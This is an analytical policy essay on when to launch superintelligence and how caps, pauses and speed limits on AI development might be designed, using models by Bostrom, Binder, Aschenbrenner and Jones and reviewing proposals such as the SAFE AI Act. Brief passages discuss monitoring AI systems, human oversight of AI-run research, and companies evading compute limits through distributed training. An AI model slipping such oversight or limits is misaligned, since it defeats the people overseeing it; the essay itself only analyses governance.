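Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. Discounting future years of life by 3 per cent a year makes the distant centuries of a very long life worth much less, which lowers the 97 per cent threshold to about 44 per cent. It can also make the best wait extremely long, such as 142 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 0.1 per cent a year, or 825 years if it starts at 99 per cent. Waits shorten again if life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer, and lengthen somewhat if each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens them, because people who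 are poor, old or ill have less to lose.

### Pausing late, and testing

These versions assume that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest just after a superintelligent system exists and before anyone deploys it widely, because they can then study the system itself. So he divides the wait into two phases, before and after the system is ready.

In one scenario the system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent a year for the five years after that, and 2 per cent a year from then on. If the risk today is 50 per cent, the best pause after the system is ready lasts 1.3 years, until the two periods of rapid progress end. That pause cuts the remaining risk by nearly half, while waiting another five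 years would cut what is left by less than a quarter.

If people could also choose when the system arrives, the best plan in this scenario would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends on people pausing once the system is ready. Bostrom favours a pause by the leading developer, but he puts the current lead at a few months, so a developer that paused for 1.3 years would probably lose it. A longer pause would need government involvement, and he suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. If people hurried to build the system and then failed to agree on a pause, they would face the plan's extra danger without getting its main benefit.

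In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its risk. The tests are weak but informative. Leaving aside the effect of safety work, a single pass would lower the average estimate from 50 per cent to about 20, and a single failure would raise it to about 80.

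Bostrom compares the best fixed launch date with the best policy for responding to the tests. In one scenario, where the system is available today, the best fixed date is 3.9 years away, and the risk at launch averages 22.9 per cent. With tests, the average wait is 5.1 years and the average risk is 20.6 per cent. The wait is about 1.4 years if the system was fairly safe initially, but nearly nine years if it was extremely dangerous. In another scenario, testing brings the average launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. On balance, people do better with tests than with a fixed date in all eight scenarios, although the largest gain is under 4 per cent.

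The gain is a form of quasi-option value, since it comes from learning before choosing. A cap gives up this gain if it ends on a set date or has no procedure for ending early after good results. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results, which means that q, in the earlier notation, has to be low.

### What changes if future people count

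Bostrom also planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk, but he left that for future work that he says "might never get done". Binder's rule gives a rough idea of how much the timing would differ. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. In Bostrom's model with discounting, better lives and diminishing returns to extra years, people should launch after 8.4 years, when the risk is 21 per cent. Under Binder's rule, with a 0.1 per cent yearly danger to civilisation, they should wait about 38 years, until the risk is about 1 per cent.

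In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom published only the analysis that favours speed. He accuses him of a motte-and-bailey, encouraging a bold conclusion while being ready to retreat to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one moral perspective, but policymakers may read the paper as advice. The complaint has some force, because Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy and then ends with a practical maxim. But the maxim also calls for being ready to slow down at the most dangerous stage, which Häggström's title leaves out.

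Häggström also points out that the model measures how long and how well people live, rather than what they want. He expects most people to refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Jan Kulveit objected similarly in the comments on Bostrom's paper that many people want their children to live happily and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but may still want an analysis of the risks. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that the calculation includes what the patient cares about.

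One reader tested how much this matters by rerunning the model for people who would give up some of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, purely self-interested people should launch after eight months, with an average of 1,120 years ahead of them. People willing to give up a tenth of that would wait 11 years, when the risk would be about 6 per cent, compared with about 19 per cent at eight months. People willing to give up half would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table. A modest concern for people not yet born is therefore enough to lengthen the delay from months to years, without giving every possible person full weight. Another reader defended Bostrom's starting point by arguing that full weight for possible people makes the interests of everyone now alive negligible, but this objection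 doesn't apply to people who would sacrifice only a tenth of their life expectancy.

The worst outcome in the model is an early death, and several readers thought that AI could do worse, for instance by giving a few people absolute power over everyone else. Suppose that a failed launch would be as bad as 1,400 years of good life would be good. The go/no-go condition becomes

(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 > 40,

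and the threshold falls from 97 per cent to about 49.

Others objected that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years would carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main tables in effect assume that it won't happen.

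If the model gives a wait of three years today, it will give two years a year from now, because safety research continues during the wait and lowers the risk. A reader's objection that the model would give three years again next year, so that the launch would never come, is therefore wrong. A pause could still become permanent for other reasons, such as procrastination or changing generations of officials.

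### Growth as a danger and as a protection

Binder and Bostrom treat a launch as a single event. Economists have asked more broadly whether a civilisation is safer if it grows quickly or slowly.

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, people care more about safety as they get richer, because each extra purchase adds less to their lives while staying alive matters as much as ever. A society therefore accepts danger for the sake of growth while it is poor and spends heavily to reduce it once it is rich, so the yearly risk rises at first and later falls. Aschenbrenner suggests that we may now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on prevention. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but bring the safer period closer, and even a short period of stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's prospects.

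Suppose the dangerous period would last 200 years at the present rate of growth, with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk would be about 18 per cent. If growth were twice as fast, the period would last 100 years and the total risk would be about 10 per cent. But if doubling the speed of growth also doubled the yearly risk, the total risk would still be about 18 per cent.

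Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. They criticise earlier research for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. Permanent stagnation can still lower transition risk, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), because people never carry out the most advanced experiments. If growth only brings those experiments forward, it doesn't change their total risk. If rushing makes them more dangerous, growth can be too fast, but the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

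A simple example shows how this works. Suppose that N dangerous experiments lie between a civilisation and safety, and that it carries out g of them a year. The experiments take N/g years, during which a state risk of h a year adds up to hN/g. Suppose also that haste makes each experiment riskier, so that its risk is kg, where k is a constant, and all N together add up to kgN. For small risks, the total is roughly

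N(h/g + kg),

which is lowest when g = √(h/k). If the state risk is four times smaller, the best pace is half as fast. The best pace is zero only if the state risk is zero.

The calculation assumes that the world becomes safe once the experiments are done, and that growth speeds up everything equally. One reader in a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, cited an argument by Wei Dai that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort. If so, slower growth would give safety research time to catch up. Another reader quoted Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats the world's policy on existential risk as one collective decision that maximises people's welfare. Real governments compete, and a rich world might still neglect a danger that no single country had enough reason to address. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) partly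 allow for this, saying that acceleration could add to risk if policy failed badly enough. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, Thorstad examined three arguments that humanity is passing through a time of perils, including Aschenbrenner's, and found none of them convincing. If the danger never falls, there is no benefit in trying to get through it faster.

### How much risk is growth worth?

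Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. A planner who wants to maximise human welfare chooses how many years to use an AI that raises consumption but could kill everyone. Let g now be the yearly growth in consumption, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

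g > δv.

Suppose consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent a year, and v is 6 today. The planner should start using AI, because the ratio of growth to risk is 10, which is more than v, and should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their welfare, v rises slowly. The planner uses AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and humanity has a one in three chance of dying out. If welfare instead has a ceiling, and even unlimited consumption could raise it by only a sixth, the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4 per cent. If the chance of extinction were 2 per cent a year, the planner wouldn't start in either case.

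If AI also saves lives, planners can accept a much larger total risk, as Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones's work. A rich person may not care much about another doubling of income but will probably still care about another forty years of life. Much of the disagreement between Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's 97 per cent comes from different assumptions about what people hope to gain.

Houlden's extension of the model, in *'The AI Dilemma'*, allows safety to improve during a pause. The original post included a table of the best pauses, but a correction in August 2025 explained that the code had found local rather than global solutions. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some cases. Results like these help show which assumptions matter, but they are too fragile to settle how many years of delay a government should choose.

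### Pricing a wait that might not end

Nearly all of these models evaluate a finite delay. The exceptions assume that the technology never becomes safer. In Bostrom's tables, "never" appears only when safety research makes no progress and the risk is already too high to accept. In Jones's basic model the planner stops for good, but the model assumes that the yearly risk from AI never falls and that life without AI is perfectly safe. Someone who wants a permanent cap on these grounds has to argue that more research would never make the technology safe enough, and that a civilisation could live safely without it.

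Most of the models also assume that people launch when the wait is over. In the example of Binder's rule, a 46-year wait raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 94 per cent. If a permanent cap counts as a failure, that wait is worthwhile only if r, the chance that someone lifts the cap, is at least about 0.85. A 20-year wait would keep most of the benefit, raising the chance of a good outcome to 91 per cent.

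The rule can also include the risk that the cap becomes permanent. Suppose that each year the cap has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming impossible to lift. Adding this to the 0.1 per cent chance of some other disaster makes h six times larger and cuts the best wait from 46 years to about 12. Someone who thought life under a permanent cap was half as good as a successful launch would wait about 23 years.

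## When would a cap be wise?

The expansion example can now include the chance that a cap never ends. As before, expansion has a 0.4 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.6 chance of losing 80. Without a cap, people find out which it will be, but with probability q they go ahead despite bad news, so the open choice is worth 40 − 48q. Suppose governments instead impose a temporary cap while people find out. The cap prevents the bad outcome. If expansion would be good, somebody lifts the cap with probability r, and people gain the 100. The cap is then worth 0.4 × 100 × r = 40r, which is more than the open choice when

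r > 1 − 1.2q.

If q is 0.25, r has to be above 0.7, but if q is 0.5, r only has to be above 0.4. People who doubt that they could stop a bad expansion can therefore accept a cap with a substantial chance of never ending.

The enforcers of a cap could also become a tyranny. A one in ten chance of a tyranny as bad as a failed expansion would add an expected loss of 0.1 × 80 = 8 and raise the two thresholds to 0.9 and 0.6.

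So far, the cap has blocked the whole gain. A narrower cap blocks only a share of it, f, as in the earlier comparison with a setback. If C is the expected cost of enforcement, a cap is better than none when

40f(1 − r) + C < 48q.

The left side is the expected loss from a cap that nobody lifts, plus the cost of enforcing it. The right side is the expected loss from having no cap and failing to stop.

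| Chance that people fail to stop (q) | r needed if the cap blocks the whole gain and enforcement is free | r needed if enforcement costs 8 | r needed if enforcement costs 8 and the cap blocks a fifth of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | No r is high enough | No r is high enough |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Any |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Any |

In the model, the cap works perfectly. In practice, somebody may break it, or officials may lift it at a dangerous moment. If the chance of a bad expansion under the cap is q′ instead of zero, the right side becomes 48(q − q′). A cap that cuts the chance from 0.5 to 0.25 is therefore worth only as much as one that cuts it from 0.25 to zero.

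The model also leaves out the losses from delay. If waiting loses a tenth of the gain, a cap that blocks the whole gain is worth 36r, and the threshold at q = 0.25 rises from 0.7 to about 0.78. Because the model adds everyone's gains and losses together, the death of a patient waiting for a cure is only a small part of the total.

### Conditions for a wise cap

A cap helps most when the danger is irreversible and people would probably bring it about without one. If people could repair most of the damage, cutting the loss from 80 to 8, the right side would shrink to 4.8q, and r would have to be above 0.94 even at q = 0.5. The right side is also small if existing laws and ordinary caution would stop a bad expansion anyway. Defenders of a cap on AI can point to the developments that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

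For a cap to be wise, people also have to learn while they wait. Suppose research under the cap gives evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time, while research without a cap would have revealed the whole truth. If r is now the chance that officials lift the cap when the evidence favours expansion, the cap is worth only 22.4r. The threshold for r at q = 0.5 rises from 0.4 to 0.71, and at q = 0.25 no value of r is high enough to justify the cap. But if competition makes people careless, they may learn more under a cap. If research under the cap reveals the whole truth and research without it gives the 80 per cent evidence, the threshold at q = 0.25 falls to 0.37.

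The cap should be narrow because, if nobody lifts it, f multiplies the loss. Somebody also needs the authority and a reason to lift it. Past moratoriums suggest that somebody is most likely to lift a cap when researchers want to resume work and the terms include a condition they can meet.

Finally, enforcement should not entrench the officials who carry it out, because officials who gain power from a cap make it more costly and are less likely to lift it. Suppose a modest inspectorate costs nothing and leaves r at 0.8, so the left side is 40 × 0.2 = 8. A powerful inspectorate that costs 8 and lowers r to 0.5 raises the left side to 40 × 0.5 + 8 = 28. When q is 0.5, 24 is at stake, so the cap can be wise with the modest inspectorate but not with the powerful one.

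### Permanently banning one technology

A permanent ban can meet the test if the technology has little use except to do harm. With r = 0, the condition becomes 40f + C < 48q. A ban that blocks 2 per cent of the gain and costs 1 to enforce is worthwhile if q is above about 0.04. Nobody needs to keep checking whether the world is ready for such a technology, because people would gain so little from having it.

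Biological weapons are the best real example. The 1972 convention that Joy took as a model has no end date and defines what it forbids largely by purpose. Countries may keep germs and toxins in types and amounts that peaceful uses justify. Botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, is therefore banned as a weapon, but doctors can use it to treat muscle spasms. A ban on the toxin itself would have had a higher f.

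The convention also shows that a narrow ban can fail. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. Stronger inspection would lower q′ but raise C. If anybody could build a weapon at home, even a ban on that one weapon might require the surveillance that Bostrom considers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

Few technologies are as easy to classify as a ten-gigaton bomb. The case for a permanent ban is weakest for general-purpose tools, because nobody can foresee everything they would be useful for.

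### Ways to help a cap end

An expiry clause ends a law on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead about nineteen years later, so an older law would bind a majority who had never had a say in it.

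An expiry clause matters most when lawmakers are deadlocked. Suppose that lifting a cap would be good, and that at the next review there is a 30 per cent chance of a majority for lifting it, a 30 per cent chance of a majority for keeping it, and a 40 per cent chance of deadlock. Under an ordinary law, only a majority for lifting ends the cap, so r is 0.3. With an expiry clause, deadlock also ends it, so r is 0.7. The clause makes no difference if most lawmakers want to keep the cap, as Congress has shown by renewing its budget provision on embryo editing every year.

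Under an expiry clause, deadlock can also end a cap that ought to continue. Madison raised a similar worry in his reply to Jefferson, that a government's authority might lapse before a replacement was agreed. Suppose that, if expansion would be bad, there is a 5 per cent chance of a majority for lifting the cap and a 25 per cent chance of deadlock, and that expansion always follows when the cap ends. An expiry clause then raises q′ from 0.05 to 0.3. In the example, the expected loss still falls, from 30.4 to 26.4, because the benefit of the higher r outweighs the extra danger. But if a failed expansion would cause a loss of 800 instead of 80, the expected loss rises from 52 to 156, so automatic expiry suits moderate dangers better than extreme ones.

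Congress has considered an expiry clause in AI law, though for a rule that would restrict state governments. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), a bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The states would then have regained their powers unless Congress acted again.

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that a new law might expire after 20 years, or once the world's computers had performed a certain amount of computation. The second kind of expiry would help if AI began to do most of the world's thinking. A 20-year cap could then cover research that would once have taken centuries, and lawmakers would need to review it much sooner.

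Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, shows how temporary terms can help countries reach an agreement. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964, started negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and brought those into force in 1973. Forethought credits the temporary terms with helping to persuade countries other than the United States to join, since no country had to accept the first arrangement permanently. But Intelsat's members were building something they all wanted to use, which gave them a reason to reach a second agreement. Members of a treaty that only forbids things might not have such a reason.

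A cap can also depend on events instead of dates. An "if, then" rule can set when a cap begins, as with a limit on space resources that applies only after AI has started to improve itself very rapidly. It can also set when a cap ends. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal of the second kind by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. AI companies would adopt common limits on how advanced their models may be, and each would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to a stated standard. Jared Kaplan, who holds the equivalent post at the rival company Anthropic, welcomes shared measures for setting the pace.

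Such a rule can raise r without raising q′ much, because officials lift the cap only after the danger has fallen. But someone has to decide when the companies have met the condition. If the companies decide this themselves, the people most eager to go ahead will be judging whether it is safe.

### Limits on speed

A speed limit avoids part of the problem because it only delays capability, even if nobody ever repeals it. A strict limit can make the delay very long.

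Rivals may break the limit to get ahead. Forethought describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. Its essay argues that the two sides could still cooperate, because they would face the choice repeatedly and could probably detect cheating.

Suppose two countries agree to go slowly. Each gains 3 a year while both keep the agreement and 1 a year once both are racing. A country that breaks the agreement gains 5 in the first year, and its rival then races too. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the situation ends for some other reason. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/0.1 = 30 and breaking it is worth 5 + 0.9 × 1/0.1 = 14, so both countries should keep it. But if a single year of racing alone could bring a decisive advantage worth 100, each would be tempted to cheat. Forethought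 acknowledges this danger, since AI might advance so quickly at its peak that a country that cheated could overtake the leader before the leader found out.

Speed limits on hardware would be easier to enforce than limits on software. Countries could agree to build only a certain number of chips or power stations a year, and their rivals could largely observe how many they built. One country could also move first by announcing a limit on new power stations and keeping to it, giving its rival a chance to respond. According to the essay, most leaders would probably want some limit, because they could lose their positions if the economy doubled every six months.

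### Four proposals for AI

In *Close the Gates* (2024), an essay first circulated in 2023, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued against developing AI systems significantly more capable than the leading ones of the time: "Not now, perhaps not ever." He proposed an indefinite limit on the computation used to train a single neural network, and a limit on how fast such a network could run. He estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

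Aguirre's argument depends on a low f. He believed that humanity could get nearly all the benefits it really wants from AI below the limit. If the limit blocked only 5 per cent of the gain, the loss from keeping it for ever would be 2 in the example. If Bostrom is right that superintelligence could end disease and ageing, the limit might block nearly all of the gain, and the loss would be close to 40. Aguirre also listed technologies that people have chosen not to develop or advance further, including human cloning and advanced biological weapons. These show that restraint is possible, but they are weak evidence about f for AI, because few people ever wanted human cloning or deadlier germs.

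His proposal would still let people choose to develop superhuman systems, carefully and "as a species", if some benefits turned out to require them. But if that meant every major power had to agree, any one of them could keep the cap in place. AI companies have since gone far beyond GPT-4, so the proposal now matters mainly as an early version of later ones.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre helped to found, published the Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal with no legal force. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can develop it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The cap is designed to be temporary. It is also narrower than Aguirre's limit, since companies could still build AI that falls short of superintelligence.

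The conditions clarify what people would be waiting for, but not who would decide whether they had been met. Nobody is required to count the scientists or hold a vote, and a determined minority could argue that agreement was not broad enough. Requiring both conditions also lowers r. Suppose superintelligence has become safe, and each condition then has a 70 per cent chance of being met, independently of the other. The chance that both are met is 0.49. That is high enough to justify a cap that costs nothing to enforce if q is 0.5, but too low if q is 0.25 or if enforcement costs 8. A government that adopted the Statement could improve these odds by naming a scientific panel and setting a date for a referendum.

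The public condition also gives people a say over superintelligence, which would affect everyone, and the example leaves this purpose out. People may reasonably refuse a risk even when the expected gain is large. If a cap lasts because a well-informed public still opposes the technology, it has not failed in the way that a cap kept in place by deadlock has.

Also in 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted an international agreement to restrain AI, which Barnett summarises. Countries would ban AI training that uses more than a fixed amount of computation. They would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that could make the limit useless. Inspectors would check each country's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

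The restrictions on research make this a true cap. Aguirre reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 100 million times in ten years, or about sixfold a year. If better methods also make each operation three times as useful every year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites, effective computation grows about nineteenfold a year and increases a thousandfold in a little over two years. If a treaty fixes the amount of computation but leaves research unrestricted, the same increase takes about six years. A fixed limit on computation therefore only slows growth unless governments also restrict research or keep lowering the limit. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months.

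Such restrictions would be intrusive. Barnett suggests that inspectors could track AI researchers and interview them regularly. If countries did not trust the devices that monitor chips, they might have to switch the chips off and let their rivals confirm it, and people would then lose the AI they already use. In the example, both measures would raise C, and shutting down existing AI would also raise f.

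An agreement like this needs two kinds of exit. Members need a way to raise the limit together, so they can end the cap once they have learned enough. Each member also needs the right to leave on its own, as in the 1963 nuclear test treaty, so that one government cannot trap the others. But a single departure could restart the race and end the cap while the danger remains. A long notice period would help, as would a rule that inspections continue until it runs out.

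The most recent proposal is more limited. On 19 November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, the bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors published a draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

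Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, regard the bill as the first to deal directly with the pace of AI development. A federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on what they use to develop their most advanced models. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, the office could forbid companies to let AI do AI research with no people involved.

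The bill meets several of the conditions. Its limit on growth would apply only to the most advanced models, and a company that obeyed it could keep improving them and learn as it went. The federal office could loosen the limits without a new law, which raises r, though it could loosen them too soon under pressure from the industry. The sponsors describe the bill as a minimum that states may exceed. That could make limits harder to lift, because a company might still have to obey a strict state's rules after Congress or the federal office relaxed its own.

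One weakness of the bill is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. At the rates Barnett cites, reaching a given level of capability would by then take between a fifth and less than a four-hundredth of the computation it takes today. The bill would also leave other countries free to go faster, and it is still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter.

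Some AI companies favour a limit of this kind, even though it would apply to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses five principles for legislation from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, including a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people in control. On Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, but objects to Amodei's view that good practice can make the risks very small. He also points out that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence while it tries to set an example.

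### Can anyone show that AI is safe without building it?

A common objection to caps like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence is that researchers can't learn whether a superintelligent system is safe until they have one to study. If so, the Statement's condition of scientific consensus on safety could never be met, and a cap meant to be temporary would be permanent. Bostrom's work on timing partly supports this objection, since he expects safety research to advance fastest once the system exists.

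Weaker systems do provide some evidence about stronger ones. According to Kaplan, researchers can use measurements from the first stage of a model's training to forecast how strong it will be afterwards. But Aguirre warned that forecasts are less reliable for broad abilities than for narrow measures, and that new abilities in larger models are hard to predict. Researchers may therefore know roughly how much better the next model will be without knowing what it will be able to do.

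Raising the ceiling in small steps would help developers notice danger before they reach it. Suppose warning signs appear only in systems within a factor of ten of a dangerous level. If each new system is three times as capable as the last, developers will build at least two in that range before they reach the dangerous level. With hundredfold steps, they may skip the range entirely. This favours limits on how fast capability grows and a series of modest ceilings over one ceiling that officials must either keep or abolish.

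The last step could still be dangerous, even as a trial, because deleting a catastrophically dangerous model may not undo the mistake of training it. Barnett adds that people may be most tempted to build such a model when it can automate AI research, because its danger is less obvious.

The best reply is to require something short of proof, as biologists did in 1975 when they accepted better containment of recombinant DNA. Pachocki's proposal does the same for AI by making the test whether people can understand and monitor a model's behaviour. Companies can work towards that with their current models. It is harder to know whether a system much cleverer than its monitors would remain under control, and the objection still applies there.

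### What should a limit measure?

A cap also needs a measure of capability, and the usual choice, the amount of computation used in training, is a poor one. Aguirre cites an estimate that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a limit set at that figure in 2023 would allow models in 2026 that would have needed 27 times as much computation three years earlier.

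Companies can also get more from a given amount of training. They can build on a model they already have, which Aguirre notes may take far less computation than starting again. They can let a finished model work on a problem for longer, which Barnett warns might make a permitted model dangerous. If companies learned to train one model across many small groups of chips, inspectors who watched only large data centres could miss the training. Barnett's suggestions include limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

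Inspectors can find data centres and count chips, so computation is easier to check than better measures of capability. A limit on computation can slow AI even though computation is a poor guide to how capable a particular model is.

Pachocki's common limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, according to Kaplan. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20, its loss is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. If it improves to 1 in 10, its loss falls to about 2.3. A cap on capability would then be a minimum permitted loss. Unlike a limit on computation, it would apply to a model that had become better at predicting text through better methods.

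Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, when reinforcement learning teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company that had reached the floor could therefore put more effort into the second stage and still produce a more capable model. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their results to be comparable. Kaplan thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system would have to make up for them.

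For a rule against AI improving itself, measuring what happens inside the companies may be more useful than counting operations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but outsiders can't check them by external observation, as they can a data centre.

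*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Even people who had seen the removed evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Government evaluators working inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would not have to depend on a company's permission. But if they also had to keep the evidence secret, the public and foreign governments would have to take their word that a limit was working, or that it was time to lift it.
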